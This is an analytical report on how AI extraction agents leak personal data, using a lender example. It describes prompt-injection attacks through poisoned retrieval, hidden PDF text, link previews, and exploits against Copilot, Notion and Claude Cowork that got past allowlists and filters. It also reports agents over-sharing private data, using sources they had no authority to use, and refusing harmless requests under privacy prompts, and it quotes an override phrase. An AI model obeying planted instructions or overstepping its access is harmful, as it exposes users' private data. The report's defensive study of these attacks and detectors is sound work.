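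The researchers overcame this barrier by tuning the text to rank highly for a particular question. The search then returned it almost every time, across eight embedding models. They needed no access to the archive's other contents, and the tuning cost as little as 21 US cents per question. In a test with several cooperating agents, a user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic. A single poisoned email made GPT-4o send out SSH keys, which give access to other computers, in about 80% of trials.

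The lender in the example reads Dana's documents directly, so this barrier never protected it. If the lender also let its agent search earlier uploads for similar cases, a document from one applicant could reach the model while it worked on another's application, perhaps months later. Checking the files in the current application would not find that document.

### Leaks that leave no trace in the answer

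Software sometimes adds text to the prompt that nobody asked the agent to read. Many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any web address they find and give the model the page's title, description and other metadata. If Dana's pay slip includes a link to her employer's website, the preview could add text to the prompt from whoever controls that page.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In each of 480 trials, the user asked for a summary of a web page that contained an instruction to send a secret from the agent's prompt to the attacker's server. The researchers put the instruction in the page's title, description or body, or in a link. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 88% of the trials. In 95% of the successful attacks, the user received a harmless answer that gave no sign of the request. In 120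 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

An operator can infer little about other systems from the 88% figure. Lan and colleagues put the secret directly in the prompt, gave the agent almost no other instructions and tested only one model. They describe the success rate as a lower bound because they used simple attack texts, but they also say the set-up favoured the attacker, and the second point seems more important. The finding about the harmless answers should hold more widely. The agent sends the data in a tool call before it writes its answer, so the answer need not mention it. In the lender's case, the loan officer could receive five correct fields after the agent had sent Dana's identity number elsewhere.

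Lan and colleagues also told the agent to split the secret into four parts and send each in a separate request. This made the attack less reliable, because the agent contacted the server in only 77% of the split trials, compared with 99% of the others. It also made the leak harder to recognise, as the share of trials in which the first request contained recognisable secret data fell from 97% to 26%. The paper reports 16% for the first three requests together, which can't be right under its own definition because those three include the first. The exact numbers may therefore be unreliable, but an operator who inspects each request separately could clearly miss a secret sent in pieces.

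### Three demonstrated attacks on commercial products

Researchers staged all three of the attacks below, and the accounts include no reports of criminals stealing data in the same way. Such thefts could have gone unreported, since the user may notice nothing unusual when data leaks like this. The demonstrations show that these methods work in products with real safeguards.

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security built it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attacker sent an employee an email that looked like routine business. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the instructions in it. Copilot then put sensitive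 details from anything the employee could access into the address of an image, which the employee's software loaded without a click.

The attack got past three of Microsoft's safeguards. The company's classifier for injected instructions missed the email because the text read like a request to a human colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not recognise one way of writing them. The browser blocked images from unapproved sites, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request.

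Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and announced it in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks that researchers had already shown in other products. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far in calling it the first known case in which someone weaponised a prompt injection to take data from a production system.

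The September 2025 attack on Notion's agent began with a PDF that contained white text on a white background. Willison, in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, credits the attack to Abi Raghuram, who published it the day after Notion released the agent. He notes that the agent was using Claude Sonnet 4. According to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after data leak*, the file looked like a customer feedback report and its hidden text resembled an internal work instruction. The text presented the attacker's server as one of the company's internal systems and made the agent put clients' names and the revenue from each into the web address for its search.

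Notion responded with a security update and published guidance that describes prompt injection as an industry-wide challenge and lists abuse of the web search tool as a risk. The update did not block every way to leak data. In January 2026, PromptArmor demonstrated another attack, which hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026) summarises. Hidden text in a CV made the agent add an image to a page that tracked job applicants, and the image's address contained the page's contents. Notion asked the user whether to trust the address, but the browser requested the image without waiting for the answer, so the data leaked even if the user said no.

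The attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, is closest to the lender's situation because the stolen file is a loan document. PromptArmor published the attack in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* in January 2026, two days after Cowork's launch. The victim gives Cowork access to a folder of property documents, then uploads a Word file found online. The file is presented as a "skill", a set of instructions that teaches the agent a task, but it also contains instructions hidden in tiny white text. Cowork follows them and uploads the largest available file, a loan estimate with financial figures and partial social security numbers, to the attacker's account without ever asking the user for approval.

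Cowork allowed outgoing traffic only to a list of approved domains. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the list included Anthropic's own service, where any customer can store files. The hidden instructions supplied the attacker's access key, so the upload went to an approved address but into the attacker's account. If the lender approved a cloud storage provider by its address alone, its agent would have the same weakness. PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, but also made the more capable Opus 4.5 send out customer records by the same route in a different scenario.

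Anthropic knew about the flaw before the launch. PromptArmor writes that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had reported it in Anthropic's chat product, and that the company acknowledged it without fixing it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) traces it to Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in October 2025. Anthropic had advised Cowork users not to give the agent access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions. A lender could not have followed this advice, because its agent has to read sensitive files. After PromptArmor's report, Anthropic began updating Cowork's isolated environment to restrict file access, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

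## How agents leak unrelated fields without an attacker

An extraction agent can expose Dana's identity number even when nobody has tampered with her documents. The developer may have asked for too much data, the model may add details nobody requested, or the surrounding software may copy more text than the next step needs. A defence that only looks for planted instructions can't prevent these leaks, because they happen without any.

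### Fields that invite extra data

Suppose the lender's developer builds the income check from a schema the company already uses for identity checks. The developer adds the pay and balance fields but forgets to delete the national identity number. The model then returns that number for every applicant, and format validation accepts it because the schema lists it. The mistake could go unnoticed for a long time because every value is correct.

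Large schemas can also make extraction less reliable. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 35 PDFs from five kinds of document. No model produced any valid output on financial reports, whose schema had 369 fields. Credit agreements had a schema of 13 fields and the highest pass rate, although most ran to more than 100 pages. The test included only seven financial reports, and they also required very long outputs, so the number of fields may not be the whole explanation. Still, the lender has a reason beyond privacy to write a separate schema for each task.

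The model may also extract unneeded data to fill an optional field. It can leave a field called "other identifiers" empty, but a pay slip usually contains something that fits. *HUGO-CS* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a system that extracts data from scientific papers about cold spray, a method of coating surfaces. The model often filled certain fields with summaries of information it had already entered elsewhere, while human labellers tended to leave those fields empty if they had nothing new to add. The repetition did little harm there, but in the lender's system, software that removes a value from one field before sharing the record could miss a copy in another.

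Some models also fill a field when the document contains no answer. *The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025) tested this on passages from court judgments that did not contain the requested item. LLaMA 2, which is an old model, did very poorly with 7 billion parameters and much better with 70 billion. The researchers also tried to reject wrong answers by setting a minimum confidence, but found no useful threshold because the model was sometimes very confident in a wrong answer.

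If the lender adds a free-text field called "notes" for anything unusual, the model might write that Dana's pay fell in June because she was on medical leave. The note is true and a loan officer might find it useful, but it puts health information in a record that goes to the credit-scoring partner. *ToolMinimize* identifies free-text fields as the main route for over-sharing. In one of its tests, a user asked for help emailing a manager about a day off, and all three models included the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs" in the email.

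### Data from other documents, records and logs

A model's context is all the text it receives as input, including anything left from earlier work. Suppose the agent processes Dana's application and then another applicant's without clearing the context. If the second applicant's bank statement has no closing balance, the model could return Dana's. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova et al., 2025) describes a similar mix-up. An agent had to add someone to a software project, and its background text contained a current account name and one from a previous employer. The user's instruction clearly specified which account to add, but the model still appeared to confuse them.

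Missing information can also lead an agent to search elsewhere. *GapLeak* (2026) found that when web agents working towards a goal lacked information, they turned to sources they had no authority to use. If Dana's pay slip didn't show her employer's name, the lender's agent might open an earlier application to find it. That whole application would then be in the context, where the model could copy from it into a field or message.

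Tools often return more than the agent requested. The lender's look-up tool returns a complete customer record even when the agent needs only an account number, and the model may pass the whole record to the messaging tool. In an example from *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to email a payment date to an auditor, and the agent also sent the card number and security code. According to *ToolMinimize*, when one agent delegates part of a task to another, it typically forwards the full conversation, and the receiving agent may then pass pieces of it to its own tools.

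Logs can expose data even when the model makes no mistake. A developer investigating an extraction error may configure the software to save every prompt. The logs then contain the full text of Dana's pay slip and bank statement, even though the agent returned exactly the five fields it should have. A better model or a shorter schema would not prevent this, because the software saves the text before the model produces any output.

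### How often models over-share in tool calls

*ToolMinimize* opens with an experiment on how often models put unneeded personal data in tool calls. The researchers wrote 20 everyday requests that contained personal details, such as a request to check the weather near a doctor's office. Each request needed one or two tools from a set that covered weather, calendars, search, email and maps. The researchers marked which details each tool needed.

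Three models then received the requests, once with an ordinary system prompt and once with explicit instructions to limit personal data, along with examples, for a total of 120 queries. Under the ordinary prompt, 81% to 88% of tool calls contained at least one unnecessary sensitive item. With the privacy instructions, 36% to 76% did. In one call, a model sent a weather service a full street address and the words "cardiology appointment at 2pm", although the service needed only the city.

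These rates somewhat overstate the problem, because a call counted as a leak even if it included only one unneeded item. Under the ordinary prompt, the models sent 35% to 41% of the unneeded items they could have sent, or about one per call.

The researchers argue that over-sharing is structural because the helpfulness that makes agents useful also leads them to include all the information they have. Their results only partly support this. Privacy instructions cut GPT-4o's over-sharing rate from 81.5% to 36%, so much of its over-sharing depended on what the operator told it. Llama 3.3's rate fell only from 81% to 76%. For five of the 20 requests, including searches about addiction, child custody and bankruptcy, the instructions failed on every model. This may be because the sensitive subject was part of the search itself, which left less to remove.

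The experiment is weak evidence of the lender's own leak rate. The researchers chose requests that contained personal information, and they acknowledge that their larger set of test scenarios also contains an unusually large amount of private data. Each model received 20 requests per condition, so one or two different outcomes would noticeably change a percentage. All three models date from 2024, and their developers have since released several newer generations. None of the tasks involved extracting fields from a document, so the results apply more to the lender's look-up and message calls than to its returned fields.

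### Web agents with private background text

Zharmagambetov and colleagues ran a larger test with no attacker. As in the lender's system, the private data came from background text rather than the user's request. The researchers wrote 246 tasks for agents using working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. Each task came with a chat, email thread or set of notes that contained both the information the agent needed and private facts it didn't need.

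In one task, the agent had to approve a code change with a short comment. The background conversation mentioned that a colleague called Rachel would soon be away. The agent approved the change but mentioned her absence in the comment. GPT-4o checked the text of every action for such leaks, but it was also one of the models under test, so some caution about the scoring is reasonable.

The researchers then added a privacy prompt with a warning that the background text might include details the agent shouldn't use, a list of the kinds of data that counted as sensitive, and worked examples. Three models appear in both this study and the ToolMinimize experiment. For each, the table shows the share of tool calls with unneeded data in ToolMinimize and the share of web tasks in this study in which the agent leaked a private fact.

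| Model | Tool calls, ordinary prompt | Tool calls, privacy instructions | Web tasks, ordinary prompt | Web tasks, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% | 36.2% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 76.2% | 11.8% | 6.1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet over-shared in nearly nine of ten tool calls but leaked in only one of ten web tasks. Much of the difference probably arises because the two studies counted different things. *ToolMinimize* counted any excess detail, such as a street address where a city would do, while Zharmagambetov and colleagues counted only private facts deliberately made irrelevant to the task. Claude also completed only 35% of the web tasks, which gave it fewer chances to leak. But low completion can't fully explain its low leak rate, because GPT-4o mini completed about as many tasks and leaked in 46%. Neither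 set of figures is a reliable estimate for an operator's own system.

The web study is more useful for showing where leaks occur. With the ordinary prompt, at least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that required writing a forum post, but in only 1 of the 26 that required adding a product to a wish list. Models generally leaked most in tasks with long written outputs. This supports the concern about the lender's notes field and suggests that short fields such as the pay date carry much less risk.

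The privacy prompt worked mainly on forum posts, where the number of tasks with a leak fell from 89 to 18. Among the other 150 tasks, the number fell only from 73 to 55, and among the 20 of those that involved comments on code changes, it rose from 10 to 11. A lender that tests a privacy instruction only on its longest field could therefore overestimate the benefit elsewhere. The prompt also lowered agents' task completion rate by 2 to 6 percentage points, mostly because they refused harmless requests such as commenting on a post.

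Zharmagambetov and colleagues also tried having GPT-4o remove unneeded data from the background text before the agent started, and having a model check the final output. They considered neither result satisfactory.

### The missing measurement for document extraction

No published study appears to measure how often an extraction agent returns accurate data that its task does not need. Extraction tests usually compare the model's output with a schema and a set of correct answers, so they treat every field in the schema as necessary. If the lender's schema included the identity number by mistake, the test would count returning it as correct.

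Ferguson and colleagues come closest, with scoring that separates a missing value from an unwanted one. It counts any value returned for a field that should be empty as a hallucination, meaning something the model invented. If Dana's pay slip had no employee reference and the model entered her identity number there, the scoring would count the number as invented, even though it appears on the page. An accuracy test can treat invented and misplaced values alike, but a privacy test has to separate them, because only the real number exposes Dana.

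Other tests may overlook excess values. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation that recorded which fields appeared on each invoice and penalised models only for errors in those fields. This is fair to models that correctly leave absent fields empty, but it also seems to mean that models lost no marks for filling them in.

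The evidence on over-disclosure in extraction is therefore indirect. An agent that returns five short fields in fixed formats probably leaks less often than the agents in the web study, but one that also writes notes or messages may leak about as often.

### Values that a model remembers from training

A model can also return personal data that is in neither the document nor the rest of the prompt, if it memorised the data during training. For the lender, the main risk comes from fine-tuning (further training) an existing model on customers' documents.

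Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, fine-tuned three models to answer questions about scanned documents. They then covered the answer on a page and asked the model the same question it had seen in training. The model might still have worked out the answer from the rest of the page, so they trained a second copy of each model without 4,654 of the questions. They counted an answer as memorised only if the original model could give it and the second copy could not.

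Donut, a model that reads page images without separate character recognition, memorised 63 of the answers when the researchers trained it on their sharpest images and 756 when they trained it on the least sharp. According to the researchers, this is because blurry text is hard to read, so the model can reduce its training errors more easily by memorising answers. A lender that shrinks its scans to save money on fine-tuning could therefore make memorisation worse.

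Some of the memorised answers were people's names or ticket serial numbers, and some had appeared only once in about 40,000 training examples. PaLI-3, the largest of the three models, revealed no personal data when trained on sharp images. Pinto and colleagues suggest that its broader earlier training made it rely less on memory. This result is encouraging for users of today's much larger models, but it is weak evidence because it comes from only one model.

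Pinto and colleagues present this as an attack by someone who has a copy of the document with the secret removed, but the same leak could also happen by accident. If the lender had trained its model on Dana's pay slip last year, and she applied again with her identity number blacked out, the model might fill in the number.

For Dana's data to appear in a stranger's application, the model would have to recall it while reading a different page. The researchers tested a similar case by pairing training questions with unrelated pages. Donut gave 4 memorised answers and Pix2Struct, the third model, gave 21, which is less than 0.5% of the questions. The memorised answers included people's names. The lender's risk might be even lower because it asks every applicant for the same fields, so the wording of a question would not point to any one person.

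The most effective remedy was to add, for each training example, a copy of the page with the answer removed, and to train the model to reply that the answer was not present. This eliminated memorised answers in PaLI-3 and both sizes of Pix2Struct, and left two in Donut. It also made all the models slightly more accurate on new documents. The same training might help with the optional fields described earlier, since it teaches a model to leave a field empty when the page has no value for it.

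Pinto and colleagues warn that the new reply could itself reveal whether a document was in the training data. *DocMIA* (2025) later presented attacks that try to determine this, including one that needs only the model's outputs. Such an attack can expose something private even though it doesn't recover the missing value. If the lender trained a model only on its applicants' documents, anyone who learned that Dana's pay slip was among them would know that she had applied for a loan.

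### Copilot and the confidential emails

A failure in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026 shows how ordinary software can expose data to a model without an attacker. Companies can label emails as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy to stop Copilot from processing them. In a customer notice quoted in Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft said a "code issue" had let Copilot pick up labelled emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Emails in other folders did not appear to be affected.

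Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft was still rolling out a fix on 10 February. Office 365 IT Pros notes that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so testing the policy there should have been easy. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that the two folders presumably contained whole threads, including messages from other people.

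Microsoft told ITPro that the error gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see" (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). The notice also appeared on a support site for England's National Health Service (NHS). In a BBC report carried by Ada Derana, the NHS said that the processed emails stayed with the people who created them and that no patient information had been exposed.

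If those statements are right, Copilot processed data against its customers' instructions, but no outsider received it. The lender could have a similar failure if it relies on such a rule to keep identity documents away from its agent. Even if the model worked perfectly, it could still receive those documents if the software applied the rule in one folder but not in another.

A working rule doesn't help if the operator has given people or agents too much access. John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that Microsoft considers such oversharing one of the most common risks for companies that adopt Copilot. Copilot shows employees only files they already have permission to open, but old group memberships and company-wide links often let them open far more than anyone intended.

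Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that his company had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had it. He gave no figures, and Zenity has an interest in the problem because it sells software for monitoring agents, but his explanation is convincing. Many companies rely on the effort of searching to stop curious employees from finding sensitive files, and an agent removes most of that effort. A loan officer with permission to open every customer's file would rarely look through thousands, but an agent with the same permission could search them all to answer one question.

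## The case for stopping the instruction

An injected instruction can cause a leak only if the model receives it and obeys it. If an operator could reliably prevent either step, a doctored pay slip would influence the lender's agent no more than a clean one. The agent could keep all four of its tools, its access to the customer database and its notes field. Supporters of this approach see that as its main advantage, because limits on access and checks on outgoing values have drawbacks even when nobody is attacking.

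In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on how it tested the model, Anthropic calls preventing prompt injection one of its highest priorities. Anthropic points out that a single text planted in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't need to pick a target.

Extraction is probably the easiest case for this approach. An office assistant sometimes has to follow instructions in a document, but the lender doesn't want its agent to follow any in Dana's pay slip, so a model could ignore them all and still extract the data just as well.

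### Screening the file

Murray's tool, PhantomLint, looks for text that reads like a command but isn't visible on the page. It splits a PDF into blocks of text and uses a small model to compare short stretches of each block with a list of ten phrases by meaning. If it finds a match, it makes an image of that block's area of the page and runs character recognition on it. PhantomLint reports a hidden prompt if any words in the matching stretch are in the extracted text but not in the image.

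The method doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the text. White text, tiny text and text underneath a logo all leave words in the extracted text that don't appear in the image. Murray made 26 test documents covering nine ways of hiding text, and PhantomLint caught every one. Character recognition can sometimes read text that people can't, such as very slightly grey letters on white, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas first.

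On real files, PhantomLint found the hidden prompt in all 113 documents that had one and raised no alarm on six documents whose prompts were visible. It raised three alarms on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML, a machine-learning conference. All were false, and Murray traced them to character recognition errors.

These results probably overstate how well PhantomLint works. Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching the web for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on PhantomLint's default list. The list targets people who cheat peer reviewers and recruiters, and none of its ten phrases is about sending data or adding a field. The lender would have to write its own list, and a broader list would probably cause more false alarms. Murray chose the ICML papers because the organisers had reported hidden prompts in some of them. Their authors may have removed those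 prompts before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop. Liu and Ming's static scanner is much faster because it searches the file's internal structure instead of drawing the page. It looks for features that can make the displayed page differ from the extracted text, such as replacement text, switched-off layers and incomplete font tables. It averaged under 0.3 seconds per academic paper, while drawing the pages and running character recognition took over 20 seconds on the same hardware. At those rates, 100,000 such files would take one machine about 8 hours with the static scanner and 23 days with character recognition.

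The scanner's rules respond to all 25 gaps in Liu and Ming's study, but the researchers wrote the rules for those gaps. On seven sample files from someone else's attack toolkit, it flagged five and missed the two that used metadata and invisible characters. It also flags harmless files, though its four groups of rules together flagged at most 2.7% of 5,000 ordinary PDFs from the web, mostly because of reading order. Liu and Ming therefore recommend using it to decide which files need a closer look, not to block them. If the lender ran the slower comparison only on flagged files, it would check at most 2,700 of every 100,000, which would take about 15 hours.

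An operator can't assume that its extraction software already removes hidden text. OpenDataLoader, an extractor marketed as having filters against prompt injection, removed the text in only 3 of the 11 hidden-text gaps. Kimi K2.6, a commercial model, seemed to have a filter that removed most hidden paragraphs but usually let through a few hidden characters at the end of a visible line.

PhantomLint and the scanner both look for differences between the page and the text, so neither can catch an instruction that is visible on the page. A text classifier can, because it uses only the wording. It is a small model trained to label a passage as an injection or as ordinary content. Meta's PromptGuard is a widely available example.

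### What CrackedPDFs measured

CrackedPDFs (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, July 2026) compares these kinds of detector on the same files. The researchers generated 29,322 one-page PDFs from 4,983 base documents, including invoices, forms and memos, and hid instructions in 9,774 of the PDFs. The rest were clean originals and harmless variants of the same base documents. The variants make it harder for a detector to succeed by noticing quirks of the software that generated the files.

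Their best detector is a hybrid. It combines features of the file's drawing instructions, such as the amount of white, tiny or off-page text, with the wording of the extracted text. The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged files that really contain an injection, and recall is the share of injected files that the detector flags. The formula is:

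F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a test on 2,919 files that were not used in training, the detector flagged 971 of the 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 others. Its recall was therefore 99.8%, and its precision was 92.6% (971 of the 1,049 flagged files). Its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low, was 0.960.

PromptGuard scored 0.390 on the text extracted from the same files and missed about three-quarters of the injected files. Detectors that used only the file's structure did better but scored at most 0.651, so the hybrid's advantage seems to come from combining evidence from text and structure.

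The researchers rightly discounted one detector's perfect score. The detector, a simple model based on word frequencies, had learned to recognise marker words that their own software placed around every hidden instruction. They removed those markers from the hybrid's input. As a further check, they retrained the hybrid with randomly shuffled labels, and its F1 score fell to 0.500. This is good evidence that the hybrid learned a real difference between these files, but all the injected files came from one generator.

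The hybrid was less reliable on hiding methods it wasn't trained on. With acrostics, which spell out a message using letters spread through the text, it scored the injected file higher than its harmless partner in only 42.4% of pairs, while guessing would have given 50%. With a method that uses microscopic characters, it ranked every pair correctly but had a low F1 score when separating those files from all the clean ones. Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't claim that the detector would work on scans, arbitrary real-world PDFs or files from attackers who adapt to it.

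### Ten injected files among 100,000

A third of the files in that test contained an injection. In a lender's uploads the share would presumably be far smaller, which makes the same detector much less useful than its F1 score suggests. Suppose the lender receives 100,000 documents and 10 of them are injected. If the detector performs exactly as it did in the test, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
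|---|---|---|
| 10 injected files | 10 | 0 |
| 99,990 clean files | about 4,000 | about 96,000 |

The detector catches all ten attacks, but its precision has fallen from 92.6% to 0.25%, so only about 1 in 400 flagged files is an attack. This happened even though the detector is no worse at telling attacks from harmless files. At five minutes per flagged file, an employee would need about 335 hours to review them all.

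The 4% false alarm rate is uncertain. Thienpreecha and Subramanian also report that the hybrid classified 95.9% of files correctly in a set containing the 973 injected files and their 973 harmless variants. That implies about 80 errors, so nearly all of the 78 false alarms must have been on the variants and almost none on the clean originals. The lender might get a few hundred false alarms or fewer if its uploads resembled the originals, but about 8,000 if they resembled the variants. It would have to run the detector on real customer files to find out which estimate is closer.

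The lender could also raise the score needed for a flag. This would probably prevent many false alarms while missing a few more attacks, because the detector scored a randomly chosen injected file above a randomly chosen clean one 99.8% of the time. PhantomLint's false alarm rate of 0.092% would produce only about 92 false alarms in the same 100,000 files, but Murray measured that rate on conference papers with a narrow list of phrases.

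The harm from a false alarm depends on what the lender does next. Rejecting 4,000 honest applicants' files would be absurd. In the banking tests by Alizadeh and colleagues, stopping the agent whenever a classifier flagged a possible injection roughly halved the number of tasks the agent completed, which undermines the claim that this approach preserves the agent's usefulness. But the lender could send flagged files through a slower route, for example by giving the model only images of the pages. Honest applicants would then notice only a slightly longer wait.

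### Making the model ignore commands

Some planted text will get past any screening, so the model also needs to resist it. The simplest method is to mark untrusted text. The operator's software puts special markers around a document, or inserts an unusual character between its words, and tells the model to analyse anything marked this way and never treat it as an instruction. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists it among the company's several layers of defence.

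Marking adds little overhead and requires no training, but it works only if the marks influence the model enough. It barely helped in Alizadeh and colleagues' banking tests, possibly because style can influence a model more than role tags do, as Ye and colleagues found.

Developers also train models to rank the roles marked by those tags, usually called an instruction hierarchy. The operator's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from tools and documents comes last. Developers create training examples in which these sources conflict and reward the model for following the higher-ranked one. For example, the lender might instruct the model to extract five fields, while a line in a pay slip requires the identity number too. The model should return only the five fields. The training also needs examples without a conflict, or the model may learn to refuse harmless requests.

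This training seems to protect better against attacks from users than against attacks hidden in documents. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported that in its own tests GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on the instruction hierarchy but 97.13% of indirect injections. The failure rate for indirect injections was therefore 2.87%, nearly 300 times the 0.01% rate for direct attacks, and it is the rate that matters for an agent that reads strangers' files.

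In preference training, the developer pairs an input that contains a planted command with two possible responses. One does the user's task and ignores the command, and the other obeys it. Training makes the first response more likely relative to the second, so the model learns from an example of the mistake as well as the right answer. In the lender's case, the preferred response would contain five fields and the rejected one would contain six.

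Training agents on more injection attacks can make them easier to hijack, according to research reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). Zorz also warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same attack many times. This fits Ye and colleagues' view that current defences memorise known attacks. A developer's claim to have trained on a huge number of injections is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the attacks differ from one another.

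### Developers' figures for 2026 models

Published figures are hard to compare because they depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 is unusually clear about this. Its main comparison uses a benchmark that Gray Swan, an AI security company, built with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies, Anthropic and other developers. People competed to find attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tool use and operating a computer. The benchmark contains 1,130 of the attacks that worked well across different models.

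The table shows how likely an attacker was to succeed within 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

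On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models had no extra safeguards in this test, while the other companies' models ran on their public services and may have had some, so this difference, if anything, put Claude at a disadvantage. But Anthropic chose to publish the comparison, and it warns that a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security.

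A lender that processes thousands of pay slips would be tempted to use a cheaper model, but the GPT-5.6 results suggest that this can be risky. Sol, the most capable of the three versions, did considerably better than the other two. The gap may be narrowing at other companies. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports such an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which is intended for quick, repetitive work.

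Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. But the model refused openly malicious requests in coding and computer-use tests less often than any other model Anthropic compared it with. Resisting planted commands and refusing harmful users appear to be separate skills, so an operator can't safely infer one from the other.

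Gray Swan also publishes its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Anthropic's models close behind. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a 64.7% success rate against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings, but it has commercial ties to companies it rates. Anthropic uses its attack software, and Nvidia helped develop its newest benchmarks, though Nvidia's model still came last.

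Nemotron is an open-weight model, which means its developer publishes it for anyone to run. Such models were generally easier to manipulate, according to the tracker. If the lender runs an open model on its own machines, it keeps Dana's documents away from an outside AI company, but the model may be far more likely to follow a command hidden in one of them.

These figures don't measure the leak that matters most in extraction, where an instruction hidden in a document leads the model to output personal data it wasn't meant to include. The Gray Swan scenarios involve drastic outcomes like stolen private data, destroyed files and unauthorised payments. An instruction in a pay slip to add one extra field looks much less alarming, and a model that would refuse to send money to a stranger might still add an identity number. Alizadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in older models, which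 refused to send a password but often sent a balance and an address.

### The attacker who submits many documents

Critics of this approach argue that even a low failure rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. A fraudster with enough false identities can apply for a loan hundreds of times. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, 500 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. In a successful attempt, the lender's agent would follow the attacker's instruction with full access to the customer database, because this approach does not restrict that access.

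Results for an earlier model show how quickly the risk can grow with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in a test where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. A single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, so operators can't assume that a good result in one setting will apply in another.

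Opus 5 does much better. The next table gives Anthropic's results for it, with extended reasoning switched on, against attackers who refined their methods.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
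| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The coding results support the critics, because a success rate of about half a percent per attempt still let the attacker breach 13 of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. But assuming that every attempt has the same independent chance of success exaggerates the danger, since it predicts about 27 breached scenarios. Successes must have clustered in scenarios where the model was weak. The lender therefore needs to know whether its own task is one of the weak ones, and it can't learn that from an average on someone else's benchmark.

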